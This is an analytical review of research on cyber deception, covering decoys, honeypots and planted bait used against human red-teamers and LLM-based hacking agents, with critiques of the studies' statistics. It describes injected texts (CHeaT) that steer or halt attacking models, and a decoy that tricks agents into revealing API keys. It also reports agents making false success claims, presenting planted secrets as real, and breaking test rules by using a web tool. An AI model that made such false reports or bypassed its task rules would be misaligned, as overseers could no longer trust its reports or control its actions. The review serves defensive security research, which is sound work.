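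On the first attempt, the team was not told about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines and attracted 83% of the exploits. When exploits failed, the team blamed their own typing or their tools. Learning before the second attempt that there were decoys made them more cautious but no better at recognizing them. For the third attempt, the researchers removed the decoys and told the team that they were still there. The team confidently labeled real machines as fakes and never concluded that there were no decoys. For the last attempt, the team received the decoy product's user guide. They could then avoid detection, but only by going back to older, slower methods and sending no packets of their own into the network.

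Three people repeating a task can't show much on their own, since they may have learned from one attempt to the next. The 2017 Tularosa study was a controlled experiment. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyzed the results of 123 of its 139 participants, all professional red-teamers. Each spent a day attacking an identical copy of a network with 50 real machines. Two of the four groups also had 50 decoys on the network, and two were warned that "there may be deception on the network", so one group had both and one had neither. The decoys looked real in a scan but did nothing else, so every exploit against them failed.

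The clearest comparison uses EternalBlue, a famous exploit for Windows file sharing that the researchers had left usable on several machines.

| Group | EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines, per person | Success messages, whole group | Failure messages, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 3.87 | 235 | 1,121 |
| Warning only | 3.82 | 95 | 1,092 |
| Decoys only | 2.90 | 93 | 3,015 |
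| Decoys and warning | 0.87 | 107 | 1,098 |

Participants who had both decoys and a warning attacked real machines least. The differences in success and failure messages were not statistically significant, but the high number of failures in the decoys-only group is consistent with the pilot study. People who had no reason to suspect a decoy kept repeating an exploit that could not work.

The warning helped the defender, which is surprising because many practitioners had assumed that decoys must stay secret. One explanation is that it made people look for the deception. Participants with decoys and a warning set off their first alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those with decoys only. One of them wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." This participant was the only one to identify any decoy correctly, but also mistook several real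 machines for fakes.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the paper's overall conclusion. People who had received the warning took about 175 minutes to target their first real machine, compared with 129 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. A warning without decoys had no significant effect on any measure, unlike in the pilot. Only 11 people in the group with both a warning and decoys tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 in the decoys-only group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues read this as slower progress, but the warning may also have helped some people avoid decoys. They ran many comparisons and left out the non-significant ones for lack of space, so it is hard to judge how many of the reported effects could be due to chance.

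The study was more convincing as a test of detection. Every participant who faced decoys set off an alarm before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. But decoys made up half the network, a share few companies would match, and participants had one day for a job that often takes them a week or more. They also faced no live defenders. A patient intruder who risked being caught might have scanned less.

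Part of the delay came from having twice as many machines to examine. Ferguson-Walter counts this as part of how decoys work, which is fair for a defender, but the study can't separate the effect of being fooled from the effect of extra work. She also reports that in the Moonraker study, which hid deception inside individual computers, fewer people completed their task and those who did took longer.

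Experiments like these are expensive, so Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024) built *Honeyquest*, a questionnaire that shows people what an attacker would see, such as a list of files or a web server's response. Participants can mark each line as something they would exploit or as a trap to avoid, or leave it unmarked. The 47 participants, mostly security professionals, gave 3,669 answers to questions drawn from a set of 174. They fell for the trap in 37% of answers to questions that contained one, and recognized it in 15%.

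The 37% partly reflects how freely people placed marks. Participants marked something to exploit in 44% of their answers to questions that contained neither a trap nor a real weakness. Responses also varied widely between baits. Participants flagged a file called passwords.txt as a trap about half the time, but rarely marked an added request to a logging page as either a target or a trap. Kahlhofer and colleagues conclude that good bait should be neither too obvious nor too well hidden, and that copying real weaknesses is a promising way to make it.

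Kahlhofer and colleagues measured diversion by showing the same person two versions of a question, one with a real weakness and one with a trap added alongside it. Across 216 such pairs, participants marked the real weakness 87 times without the trap and 68 times with it, a drop of 22%. The drop was statistically significant for all five tested traps together, but individually for only two: a fake header revealing an internal server (32%) and a fake developer token (27%). Participants usually marked something else before the trap, so the trap didn't work simply by being the most attractive target.

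Participants also still noticed most of the real weaknesses, despite the 22% drop. They knew that some questions contained traps and typically spent 19 seconds on an answer. A real intruder who tried the fake token without success could come back and look again, which the questionnaire did not allow.

### Why few companies adopted decoys

Greylisting spread widely, and Kucherawy and Crocker described it in 2012 as essential to filtering mail. Decoys inside company networks never became that common. Zeltser, a security practitioner who likes the technology, has seen interest in it fade several times. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* (2026), he argues that defenders spent their time on mandatory work instead. He hasn't seen a major security framework, contract or insurance policy require decoys.

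He supports this with comments from industry analysts. In 2018, a Forrester analyst said that companies saw decoys as yet another thing on the network to look after. In 2019, a Gartner analyst advised buyers to check how many hours of maintenance a product would need. Larger companies then bought four of the five leading vendors on a 2021 list, including Attivo and Illusive. Some identity and access management products now include decoys.

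This is one practitioner's account, with no data on how many companies tried decoys or why they stopped. It does fit the contrast with spam traps, which an administrator could set up once and leave to block senders automatically. Zeltser thinks faster, higher-volume AI attacks make decoys more valuable, and notes that the startup Tracebit raised $20 million in March 2026. He still doubts that decoys will become mainstream this time, because AI also gives security teams problems that seem more urgent.

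### What a language model agent changes

Worm and spam defenses benefited from the time attackers took to change their code. Many spammers took about a year to begin hanging up on spamd. An agent can make that change mid-run, after a single timeout or error message. Signatures are also much less useful against agents, since two copies of an agent may write different commands for the same task. They should still catch the public attack code that many agents download and run unchanged.

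A simple agent harness can be easier to stall than Code Red was. If the harness runs one command at a time and has no timeout, a single held connection stops the whole agent, whereas a held connection stopped only one of Code Red's hundred parallel attempts. But the operator can fix this simply by setting a timeout.

Greylisting worked because a spammer had little reason to care about any one recipient. An agent looking for any vulnerable server may likewise move on after an error, much as the agent in the Unit 42 case dropped Langflow. But an agent instructed to break into a particular company has a strong reason to retry, and retrying takes just one more tool call.

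It is harder to predict whether doubt would slow an agent as it slowed the red-teamers. An agent could also repeat a hopeless exploit, or become suspicious of real machines after reading that decoys are present. The manuals of decoy products could be in its model's training data, so it may start with knowledge that the pilot team got only on its fourth attempt. Experiments on humans can't determine the net effect of these differences and similarities.

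Detection depends less on the attacker's psychology. The Tularosa participants set off alarms because they had to explore an unfamiliar network, and an agent that has just broken in has to do the same. The pilot team eventually learned to explore without setting off alarms, but an agent that copied their slow methods would lose much of its speed advantage.

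## Questionnaire studies: whether language models choose the bait

A questionnaire is an easy way to compare people and language models because both can answer the same questions. For *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai gave the Honeyquest questions to 21 models from ten providers. The models chose the bait in 78.5% of cases, compared with 37% for the 47 people in the original study. The company's summary of the work, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), concludes that decoys will reliably catch AI attackers but won't reliably steer them away from real targets.

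### How Honeyquest scores an answer

Of the 174 questions, 80 show ordinary text, 23 contain a real weakness and 71 contain a trap, in some cases next to a real weakness. Kahlhofer and colleagues explain the scoring with this response from a web server:

| Line | Text | Label | One participant's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HTTP/1.1 200 OK | None | None |
| 2 | Server: Apache/2.4.1 | None | Trap, avoid |
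| 3 | X-Powered-By: PHP/5.1.6 | Real weakness | Exploit, second |
| 4 | X-Api-Server: /hko/api | Trap | Exploit, first |

Line 3 shows that the site runs an outdated version of the programming language PHP. Line 4 is the bait, a made-up header that seems to reveal the path to an internal server. The participant would have attacked line 4 first and line 3 second, and would have avoided line 2 for no good reason.

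If $L_D$ is the set of trap lines and $A_{Ex}$ the set of lines marked for attack, an answer counts as falling for the trap when the two overlap:

$$L_D \cap A_{Ex} \neq \emptyset$$

Here $L_D = \{4\}$ and $A_{Ex} = \{3, 4\}$, so the participant fell for the trap. By the same rule, the participant also found the real weakness on line 3. Extra marks carry no penalty, so someone who marked every line for attack would fall for every trap and find every weakness. Only 0.19% of human participants' answers had marks on every line, and the average answer had 1.8 marks.

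Kahlhofer and colleagues assigned the labels according to how they built each question, and readers often can't infer them from the text. A file called private-key.pem is a real weakness in some questions and a trap in others. People marked it for attack in 67% of answers when it was real and 66% when it was a trap. For backup.tar.gz, both figures were 61%. "Falling for a trap" in Honeyquest therefore means finding a planted line attractive, and more careful reading wouldn't always prevent it.

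### What the models chose

The 10,962 answers work out to three per model for each question. The models took the bait more often than people in all four kinds of text:

| Text shown | Models that took the bait | People who took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| File listings | 82% | 42% |
| Web server configuration files | 87% | 54% |
| Web server responses | 84% | 36% |
| Requests sent by a web application | 70% | 30% |
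| All questions with a trap | 78.5% | 37% |

They also found more of the real weaknesses, 77.6% compared with 44%.

Every model took more bait than the average human volunteer, whose rate was 37%. The models' rates ranged from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Hacking the Hackers* describes this as a higher rate than "the best human attackers", but the 37% is an average over all 47 volunteers. Twelve of them played in hacking competitions, and most of the other 35 build security products for a living.

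According to the summary, more capable models are also no better at resisting bait. The 21 models as a whole show no obvious pattern, but within two families the newer versions took the bait less often. The rate fell from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and even the lowest of these rates is almost twice the human average. Still, the 78.5% figure may not apply to later models.

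Prinos and colleagues found that the models took obvious bait, such as passwords and keys, 83% to 100% of the time. People in the original study took passwords.txt 46% of the time and private-key.pem 66% of the time. *Hacking the Hackers* gives the same figures as the rates at which people recognize such bait, contrasts them with the models' rates, and advises defenders to make bait conspicuous. People did flag passwords.txt as a trap unusually often, so they may well be warier of it than models are. But conspicuous bait also worked better than average on people, and the advice to use it isn't specific to AI attackers.

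### Naming the trap and attacking it anyway

When a model voiced suspicion of a trap in its written reasoning, it still attacked in 73.4% of cases and avoided the trap in only 20%. In the clearest example, a model called a file an obvious honeypot, reasoning that real users don't choose such conspicuous names, and then marked it for attack. Prinos and colleagues call this the recognition–action gap.

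They also found almost no correlation between how often a model recognized traps and how often it fell for them (r = 0.08, p = 0.73). Opus 4.8 recognized a trap in 98% of its reasoning and took the bait 73% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick recognized a trap in 10% of its reasoning and took the bait 68% of the time. According to the summary, this means that knowing about a trap has essentially no bearing on whether a model resists it.

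The correlation can't support that reading. Its p-value is what one would expect from 21 data points, one per model, so it compares models with each other and doesn't test whether a particular model is more careful when it suspects something. With so few points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5.

The overall attack rate of 78.5% and the 73.4% rate among answers that voiced suspicion are compatible with suspicion having some effect. If models voiced suspicion in half of their answers to questions with a trap, they must have attacked in about 84% of the rest to reach the overall rate. If they voiced it in three quarters, they must have attacked in about 94% of the rest. Recognizing the trap may therefore have prevented a fair number of attacks, though far fewer than one would expect from an attacker who wanted to stay hidden.

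Some of the published examples also fit the label poorly. Kimi K2.5 flagged lines 11 and 12 of a response as likely canaries and then attacked line 10, a trap it had failed to recognize. If the 73.4% includes answers like this one, it overstates how often models attacked something they suspected was a trap. In another example, Opus 4.7 marked a server's very old Apache version for attack while noting that it was "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing". The original questionnaire labels that version as a real weakness, so attacking it was correct under Honeyquest's scoring.

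### When marking a line costs nothing

Opus 4.7's remark makes sense for an attacker with nothing to lose. In the deterrence formula, only the loss from being caught and the cost of an attempt deter an attacker, and both are zero in a questionnaire. A model that was 95% sure a line was bait would therefore still have a reason to mark it.

People faced no penalty either, but marking lines took them time and attention, and their tutorial asked for their next move, "not an exhaustive list of all possible moves". According to the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the models had to mark which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. A model could reasonably take that as a request to mark everything of interest, much as a hired tester would list every possible weakness in a report.

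Marking more lines would by itself produce most of the main results. Suppose a question has ten lines, one of them a trap. Someone who marks two lines at random hits the trap 20% of the time, and someone who marks six hits it 60% of the time. The second person would also find more real weaknesses, attack more of the lines they suspected, and be able to mark a trap without dropping a real weakness. The models marked traps (78.5%) and real weaknesses (77.6%) at nearly identical rates, as one would expect from a respondent that marks whatever looks exploitable. People were somewhat more selective, at 37% for traps and 44% for real weaknesses.

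The best way to check whether the models are specifically drawn to bait would be to see how often they marked something for attack in ordinary text, which had nothing to find. People did so in 44% of answers, and some said afterwards that it seemed "better [to] mark too much than too little". *Hacking the Hackers* does not report this rate for the models. A rate near 44% would suggest that bait specifically attracts them, while a rate near 80% would suggest that they mark something almost every time.

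Generous marking doesn't fully explain the results, since the form also offered a mark for traps to avoid. A model that called a file an obvious honeypot could have used that mark, but it chose to attack instead. The questions have also been public since 2024, so some models may have seen them, with their labels, during training. That would more likely have helped models avoid the traps than fall for them.

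### Detection without diversion

Adding a trap next to a real weakness cut people's attacks on the weakness by 22%. The models' attacks on it rose by 9.9%, but that change was not statistically significant. According to the summary, this is because an agent working in parallel "simply grabs the bait and the real risk". The summary recommends using decoys as alarms and, when one goes off, assuming that the real target is still under attack.

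Nothing ran in parallel in this study, however. According to hrbrmstr, each model answered in a single turn from one fixed prompt, with no tools and no memory. It could mark the bait without using up anything it needed to mark the weakness. A live agent has to decide what to try first, and if its budget is limited, every command it uses on a decoy leaves fewer for the real target.

Early live tests suggest that decoys divert agents to some extent. *Perry* (2025), a framework for running decoy experiments, includes a test in which an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent about 90% of its commands to decoys. The agent stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of thirty with them. The model is old and two thefts is a very small baseline, but the decoys clearly drew most of the agent's effort. Tracebit (2026), which sells decoys, reports that deception more than halved the number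 of objectives a newer model completed in live tests.

It is therefore too early to conclude that decoys don't divert AI attackers. The recommendation is still sound advice, because a defender who wrongly assumes that an intruder is busy with a decoy may lose the real data. Wrongly assuming that the data is under attack only leads to some unnecessary work.

The detection claim has better support, partly because an alarm is useful even if the intruder suspected the bait. If agents act on most of what they mark, a model's habit of marking everything would make it easier to catch. But an agent that pursues only its first choice might never get to the bait. Marking passwords.txt in a file listing means that the attacker would open it, which sets off an alarm only if someone is monitoring the file. A fake password inside it would usually set off an alarm later, when the attacker tried to log in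 with it. Since no legitimate users took part, the study can't show how many alarms would be false.

There is some evidence that Honeyquest ranks bait correctly. Kahlhofer and colleagues tested three filenames that another team had planted on public file-hosting sites, and their participants' ranking matched the order given by real visitors' download attempts. This supports using the questionnaire to choose between baits for human attackers. It doesn't show that a 78.5% rate in the questionnaire would also be 78.5% in an attack, and nobody has done the same comparison for models.

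Horizon3.ai sells NodeZero, a product that automatically searches customers' networks for exploitable weaknesses, so it benefits commercially when companies worry about AI attackers and want to test their defenses. That is a reason to check the summary against the numbers, and in a few places the summary does claim more than they support. The commercial interest alone doesn't justify dismissing the data, and because the questions are public, another group could repeat the study at little expense.

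### What a live test would need to show

According to hrbrmstr, Prinos and colleagues themselves call for tests that put the models back into an agent harness. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* notes that researchers know little about how a model turns suspicion into attack decisions. More generally, *Beyond Guesswork* (Kahlhofer and Krieger, 2026) describes the basic methods for measuring deception as underdeveloped.

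To confirm the recognition–action gap, being caught would have to hurt. Touching a decoy could end the run or cancel the agent's stolen credentials, and the agent would have to know this in advance. Researchers would then:

1. Record what the agent wrote about each machine, file or key before it acted.
2. Have raters who can't see the outcome decide whether the agent suspected that particular item.
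3. Compare how often the agent touched decoys it suspected, decoys it didn't suspect, and real items it wrongly suspected.
4. Repeat the runs without the penalty.

If the agent touched suspected decoys almost as often as unsuspected ones despite the penalty, the gap would be real. If the penalty made it avoid suspected decoys, the 73% would mostly be due to marks having carried no penalty. Distinguishing a 73% rate from a 50% rate takes roughly 70 independent encounters in each condition, and more if many come from the same model on the same network.

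The test should also vary what the agent knows about decoys, since hrbrmstr points to an apparent conflict between Honeyquest and a live study by Tracebit. In the Tracebit study, a warning about decoys sharply reduced the attackers' success. *Rouxii* (2026), for example, adapts Honeyquest to port scans (lists of the services a machine offers) and includes two questions, out of six, that present the same target and evidence but differ in whether they warn the agent about deception.

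Testing whether decoys divert an agent requires a separate comparison. The same agent would attack two copies of a network, one with decoys and one without, and researchers would record whether and when it reached the real target. Both copies would have the same real weakness, and the agent would have the same limited budget for each. The copies must also be equally hardened, as in Ghifiardi's experiment, so that any difference comes from the decoys.

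## Laboratory attacks on decoys, planted credentials and copied systems

A live test gives an agent tools, a budget and a working target, then checks whether the agent broke in. The live tests published in 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in where researchers put the decoy. Most put it beside the real weakness, which they leave open. Ghifiardi replaced the weakness with a decoy. Roh and colleagues used decoys to identify attackers, then moved those attackers to a copy of the application.

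### Bait beside the real weakness

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents CHeaT, a tool that plants short texts in a computer's files, filenames, login banners and web page comments. One is a log entry saying that all known flaws have been fixed. Another is a message from "Mike from IT" with a link to a supposed login server, which raises an alarm when someone opens it. CHeaT can also plant three files that form a loop, each pointing to the next for the password. A notice forbidding penetration testing on the machine can make a model refuse to continue. Only one of CHeaT's 15 techniques needs prompt injection.

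Ayzenshteyn and colleagues first tested the texts one at a time. They inserted 249 of them into 17 kinds of data that an intruder typically reads, and gave the altered data to three agents running on four models. The texts worked 55% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. This measure is generous, because false information counted as working if the agent copied it into its notes, even if the attack would have continued.

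They then ran full attacks on 11 practice machines with deliberate flaws. The attacker was PentestGPT using the model GPT-4o. PentestGPT is a harness that, in its original form, proposes commands for a person to run. It attacked each machine three times without defenses and three times with ten planted texts. It completed the break-in step in 14 of 33 attempts without the texts and in none with them.

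The paper reports this as a 100% success rate on 11 machines. But the agent never broke into four of those machines even without the defense, so its failures there can't be attributed to the defense. On the other seven, the agent broke in on 14 of 21 attempts without the defense and on none of 21 with it, which is still a large effect. The testers also seem to have let the agent try later stages after it had failed earlier ones, since it gained administrator rights in all three attempts on a machine it had never entered. The numbers therefore measure success at single stages, not in complete, unaided attacks.

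A more serious problem is that GPT-4o dates from 2024. When Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare, they also recreated 13 traps from CHeaT and Mantis and planted all of them in each of 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real applications with known critical flaws and an automatic grader. Four newer models had three tries at each application. They succeeded in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application without any defense, and in the same number with the traps. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 13 of the 15 applications both with and without the traps, and GLM-5.3 exploited 11.

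The logs show how the agents got past the traps:

- They ignored six because these had nothing to do with what they were trying at the time.
- They dropped five after one or two checks. For example, one trap advertised an account named LLM with a weak password. The agent looked at the list of users, found no such account and moved on.
- They passed over two because they already had a working exploit. One of these traps used invisible characters to hide a software version, which the agent recovered anyway.

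Wang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival system, did not replicate the earlier test exactly. They moved many of the traps into web page comments, whereas Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had chosen theirs from the best-performing combinations of text and location. These differences could explain part of the gap, but two capable attackers did exactly as well with the traps as without them, so defenders shouldn't count on fixed texts to stop current agents.

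The result also weakens Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' argument that an attacker that adapts to the traps will distrust so much data that it has little left to use in an attack. When they described the traps to GPT-4o in its instructions, the traps' success rate fell from 84% to about 1%, but the model also flagged 94% of harmless data as suspicious. The newer agents got past the traps without being warned about them and without losing a single exploit. A majority vote of several detectors was less extreme, with 25% false warnings and a 14% success rate per trap. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculate that ten traps would still catch this attacker 78% of the time, but the calculation uses the many-decoys formula, which makes the questionable assumption that the traps work independently.

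### Decoys that grow as the agent explores

Wang and colleagues concluded that a decoy has to keep offering a believable next step. AgentSnare tries to do this as follows:

1. A proxy in front of the application adds pointers to a maintenance login in page headers, comments and files such as robots.txt. The application and its flaw stay as they were.
2. The agent follows a pointer, logs in without a password and finds what looks like a computer.
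3. When the agent asks for something that doesn't exist yet, such as a settings file, a small language model writes it. The file might name a database and an account.
4. Ordinary code checks that the new file agrees with everything the agent has already seen and reveals no real secret, and then stores it.
5. If the agent looks for the database later, it is there, because the program answers from the stored record.

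The small model learned from simulated attacks. At each step, a larger model proposed three versions of the decoy's answer, and a simulated attacker reacted to each. The version that kept the attacker engaged longest went into the training data.

With AgentSnare in place, none of the four models exploited any of the 15 applications in three tries. Wang and colleagues also tested two other decoys behind the same pointers. Cowrie, a widely used honeypot with a fixed imitation of a command line, left 19 of the 60 combinations of model and application exploitable. HoneyLLMd, which generates replies with a language model, left 13. All the attackers saw the same pointers, so the differences must come from what they found after following them.

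The agents sent about half of their commands to AgentSnare's decoy and could use the rest on the real application. None succeeded, which is a little surprising, possibly because they thought they already had. They submitted 724 claims of success, about four per run, and 648 of these relied on evidence from the decoy.

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the system and tested it against another attacking model, which exploited 6 of the 15 applications when there was no defense. The complete system prevented all six exploits. When a stronger general-purpose model wrote the decoy's replies one at a time, with no stored record, four exploits succeeded, although this version absorbed only 5.8 percentage points less of the agent's activity than the complete system. With only 15 applications, it is hard to tell whether the share of commands a decoy absorbs is a poor guide to how well it protects,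 or whether much of the difference between zero and four is chance.

### A much smaller effect on an easier target

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) puts a decoy page next to a page with a real SQL injection flaw, which lets a visitor insert commands into a database query. A language model writes the decoy's answers and hints more strongly at a weakness if the agent persists. Eventually the decoy asks for an API key, to try to get the agent to reveal the one its operator uses to pay for the model.

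Eight agents attacked, each with two models and three runs per model. They succeeded in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) without a defense and in 38 of 48 (79.2%) with AgentTrap. Six of the eight lost successes came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, which were also the only ones that gave away their keys. Agents running on Claude models succeeded in 17 of 18 runs without the defense and in 16 with it. Agents succeeded in 44 runs against a simple version of the decoy with one fixed answer and in 43 against a version that asked for the key after a set number of requests, so the three designs differed by six runs at most.

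With the smaller of the two DeepSeek models, CAI and PentestAgent seem to have ended all six of their runs against AgentTrap by giving up the key, which probably explains why none reached the real flaw. They may have taken the request for a key as the last step of the exploit. The Claude-based agents recognized it as an attempt to steal a credential and refused.

The real flaw in AgentTrap's test target was easy to find, since nearly every undefended attack succeeded. The CVE-Bench attackers in the AgentSnare study failed about half the time even without a defense. A decoy that takes up half of an agent's commands should matter more when the agent needs most of its budget to find the flaw. This might explain much of the difference between the two systems' results, but nobody has run both on the same target.

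### Touching the bait and getting stuck on it

*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI security agents cope with misleading material. Its 11 web puzzles were new and unpublished, so no model could have memorized the solutions. The study compared each of the easier puzzles with versions that were identical except for one added trap. The traps included a note about a fake administration page, the name of a supposed backup file and a false example of what the answer should look like.

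The table covers three openly available models, five puzzles and 14 traps. The first column is based on 25 runs per model.

| Model | Solved without a trap | Touched the bait | Solved after touching it | Solved without touching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 96% | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 88% | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76% | 47% | 28% | 65% |

GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on decoy pages, while the other two left after about four. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that an agent's robustness depends more on leaving a trap than on avoiding it.

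That is plausible, but the last two columns exaggerate the effect. A stuck agent tries more pages and is more likely to find the bait, so the runs that touched it would probably have gone worse even without the bait. Comparing all trapped runs with untrapped ones avoids this problem. GPT-OSS solved about 48% of its trapped runs and 76% of its untrapped ones, so the traps clearly hurt it. Gemma solved about 83% and 88%, a difference that could easily be chance.

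Golinelli and colleagues didn't test pages with harmless added text, so some of the harm may come from giving the agents more to read. They also report no significance tests. The results are still encouraging for a defender who only wants an alarm. With only one trap in place, agents touched it in a way the defender could record in roughly half of the runs. DeepSeek, which the traps delayed but rarely defeated, touched them most often.

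*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes RedHerring, which plants decoy flaws alongside real ones in source code for bug-hunting agents to investigate. Even a suspected decoy takes some effort to rule out, and an agent that knew there might be decoys still confirmed 37.2% fewer real flaws than an equally informed agent working on code without decoys.

### Bait in place of the weakness

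Ghifiardi also began by placing decoys beside the real weakness. A backup file contained a fake key, and robots.txt listed a fake internal interface. A model with 9.7 billion parameters requested neither. It read the real key from the debugging page and exported the records within six requests. Only two sessions used this setup, which is enough to show that an agent can bypass decoys but too few to estimate how often it will.

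Ghifiardi then moved the bait to the place where the agent had found the key. In the main experiment a 4-billion-parameter model attacked three versions of the service, 20 times each:

| Version | Debugging page | Records stolen | Attacker blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened, with bait | Serves a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

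In the one baited session that ended without a block, the agent read the page, tried a key that the gateway didn't recognize and ran out of turns.

Without the middle row, the decoy would appear to have stopped every theft. But hardening alone stopped them all, so the comparison couldn't have shown a benefit from the decoy. The agent's instructions also named the pages to look at, so the experiment doesn't test whether an attacker would find the bait on its own.

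A fairer test would include a second weakness that the defender had missed. The block might then save the records, but only if the agent used the fake key before finding that weakness. Ghifiardi didn't try this, but a separate check on Google Cloud comes close. In that check, a scripted attacker with a valid key logged in to a honeypot on the same network. Within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, the gateway was refusing the valid key, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. So an alarm can protect data even after a genuine credential has been stolen, when removing the page that leaked it would no longer help.

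This kind of block stops one client at a time. When Ghifiardi sent several agents with separate identities against the service, the gateway blocked three 39 to 59 seconds after serving the bait, and the others kept their access.

### Legitimate agents that take the bait

In one of Ghifiardi's runs, a legitimate agent took the bait and lost its access. In a later run, another legitimate agent saw the same bait and left it alone. Two agents are far too few to estimate how often legitimate agents take the bait.

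Several of these designs put bait in page comments and headers, which browsers don't display to people. An AI client may well read the raw page and see the bait. AgentSnare's proxy puts a pointer in almost every response, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many harmless agents would follow one. Wang, Yu and Sun expect ordinary users to stay away from AgentTrap's decoy page and plan to measure interference later.

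Roh and colleagues checked for false alarms by sending a harmless crawler through the application after each defended run against ARTEX. In 117 runs, their system never classified the crawler as an attacker and marked it as suspicious only twice, both times because one application had many broken links. But a crawler that follows links doesn't log in, search or try a password it has found, and those are the actions most likely to cause a false alarm.

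The AgentLSD agents had a legitimate assignment too, and they touched the bait in 39% to 57% of trapped runs. But they were instructed to look for ways to exploit the site, so they probably explored more than an agent sent to book a hotel room would.

Bait that catches more attackers may also catch more legitimate agents. The fake key caught 19 of 20 attackers because it was where they had to look, and a company's own maintenance agent might have a good reason to look there too. Bait in a more obscure place should catch fewer legitimate agents, but attackers can miss it just as easily, as Ghifiardi's first model did.

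The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Ghifiardi recommends reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block, because touching a decoy is strong evidence of malice but not proof. The router that Roh and colleagues built never moves a client from the copied application back to the real one. If it misclassified a customer's agent, the agent could keep placing orders that nobody would fill, and neither side might notice for some time. A useful next experiment would be to give ordinary agents ordinary tasks on a site full of decoys and count the alarms.

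### Moving the attacker to a copy

In 2005, Anagnostakis and colleagues proposed using a detector to flag unusual requests and sending the suspicious traffic to a copy of the system. Roh and colleagues adapted this idea to AI attackers and used language models to prepare the defense. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the application's code and lists up to ten places where an attack is likely. A second agent designs fake pages, hints and keys. Ordinary code then routes the traffic, and in the basic version no defending model runs during the attack.

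Suppose an attacker asks a download page for a file outside the folder it is supposed to serve. The router goes through these checks:

1. If it has already confirmed this client as an attacker, it sends the request to the copy.
2. If the request uses a fake key, opens a fake page or attacks one of the places on the list, the router confirms the client as an attacker. This request and all later ones go to the copy.
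3. If the request contains a recognizable attack on some other part of the application, the router marks the client as suspicious but still sends the request to the real application. It does the same when five of a client's last twenty requests were for missing pages.
4. Anything else goes to the real application.

If the download page is on the list, the attack stops at the second check, and the attacker reads a fake secret from the copy. If it isn't, the attack reaches the real application and may succeed. The defense then works only if the attacker touched a lure or attacked a listed place earlier.

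Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 CVE-Bench applications without the defense and 5 of 40 with it. Roh and colleagues developed the defense on these same applications while observing this attacker, so the result may somewhat overstate the defense's effectiveness. ARTEX, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compromised 20 of the 40 applications without the defense and none with it. On 20 further applications not used to design the defense, its compromises fell from 15 to none. Nine of the 40 defended CVE-Bench tasks had no valid ARTEX run, mostly because the agent broke the rules by using a web tool, but none of the recorded invalid runs ended in a compromise.

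ARTEX's exploits mostly still worked. They succeeded against the copies of 14 of the 40 CVE-Bench applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router usually confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after five or six requests, within half a minute.

Its success was also partly luck. The list missed the page with the real flaw in 17 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. ARTEX still revealed itself each time by touching a lure or attacking another listed page, in one case only after sending more than 31,000 requests to a page that didn't exist. An attacker that probed less widely might get through. This could be how Opus 4.8 compromised its five applications, but Roh and colleagues don't have the router's records for those runs.

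The defense also put false information into the attackers' reports. ARTEX presented a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 defended tasks, and in 20 of those it had not exploited anything. In five of the 30 reports, it correctly called one item a decoy but presented another as real. Similarly, the models that identified a trap in the questionnaire attacked it anyway. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs, so this effect may weaken with better models.

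*Stinging the Swarm* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for industrial control systems. A gate first makes sure that the real plant is safe. A copy of the plant is then used to try to extract information from the attacking agent.

### Comparing the designs

| Study | Position of the decoy | Break-ins without it | Break-ins with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (CHeaT) | Beside the weakness | 14 of 33 | 0 of 33 |
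| Wang and colleagues (AgentSnare) | Beside the weakness | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Wang, Yu and Sun (AgentTrap) | Beside the weakness | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Ghifiardi | In place of the weakness | 20 of 20, or 0 of 20 after hardening | 0 of 20 |
| Roh and colleagues, Opus 4.8 | In front of a copy | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues, ARTEX | In front of a copy | 35 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

In the AgentSnare row, a combination counts as a break-in if any of three tries succeeded, while the other rows count single runs. The targets and attackers also differ, so the table can't show which design is best.

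Only Ghifiardi included a hardened version without a decoy. The omission is understandable in the other studies, because their decoys leave the real flaw open and repairing it would by definition bring break-ins to zero. But defenders want decoys mostly for flaws they don't know about, and they can also guard against those with general precautions, such as removing debugging pages, limiting the number of requests or installing a web application firewall, which filters out requests that look like attacks. If a firewall alone had stopped most of these attacks, the case for a decoy would be much weaker. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much protection their lures add to that of a firewall.

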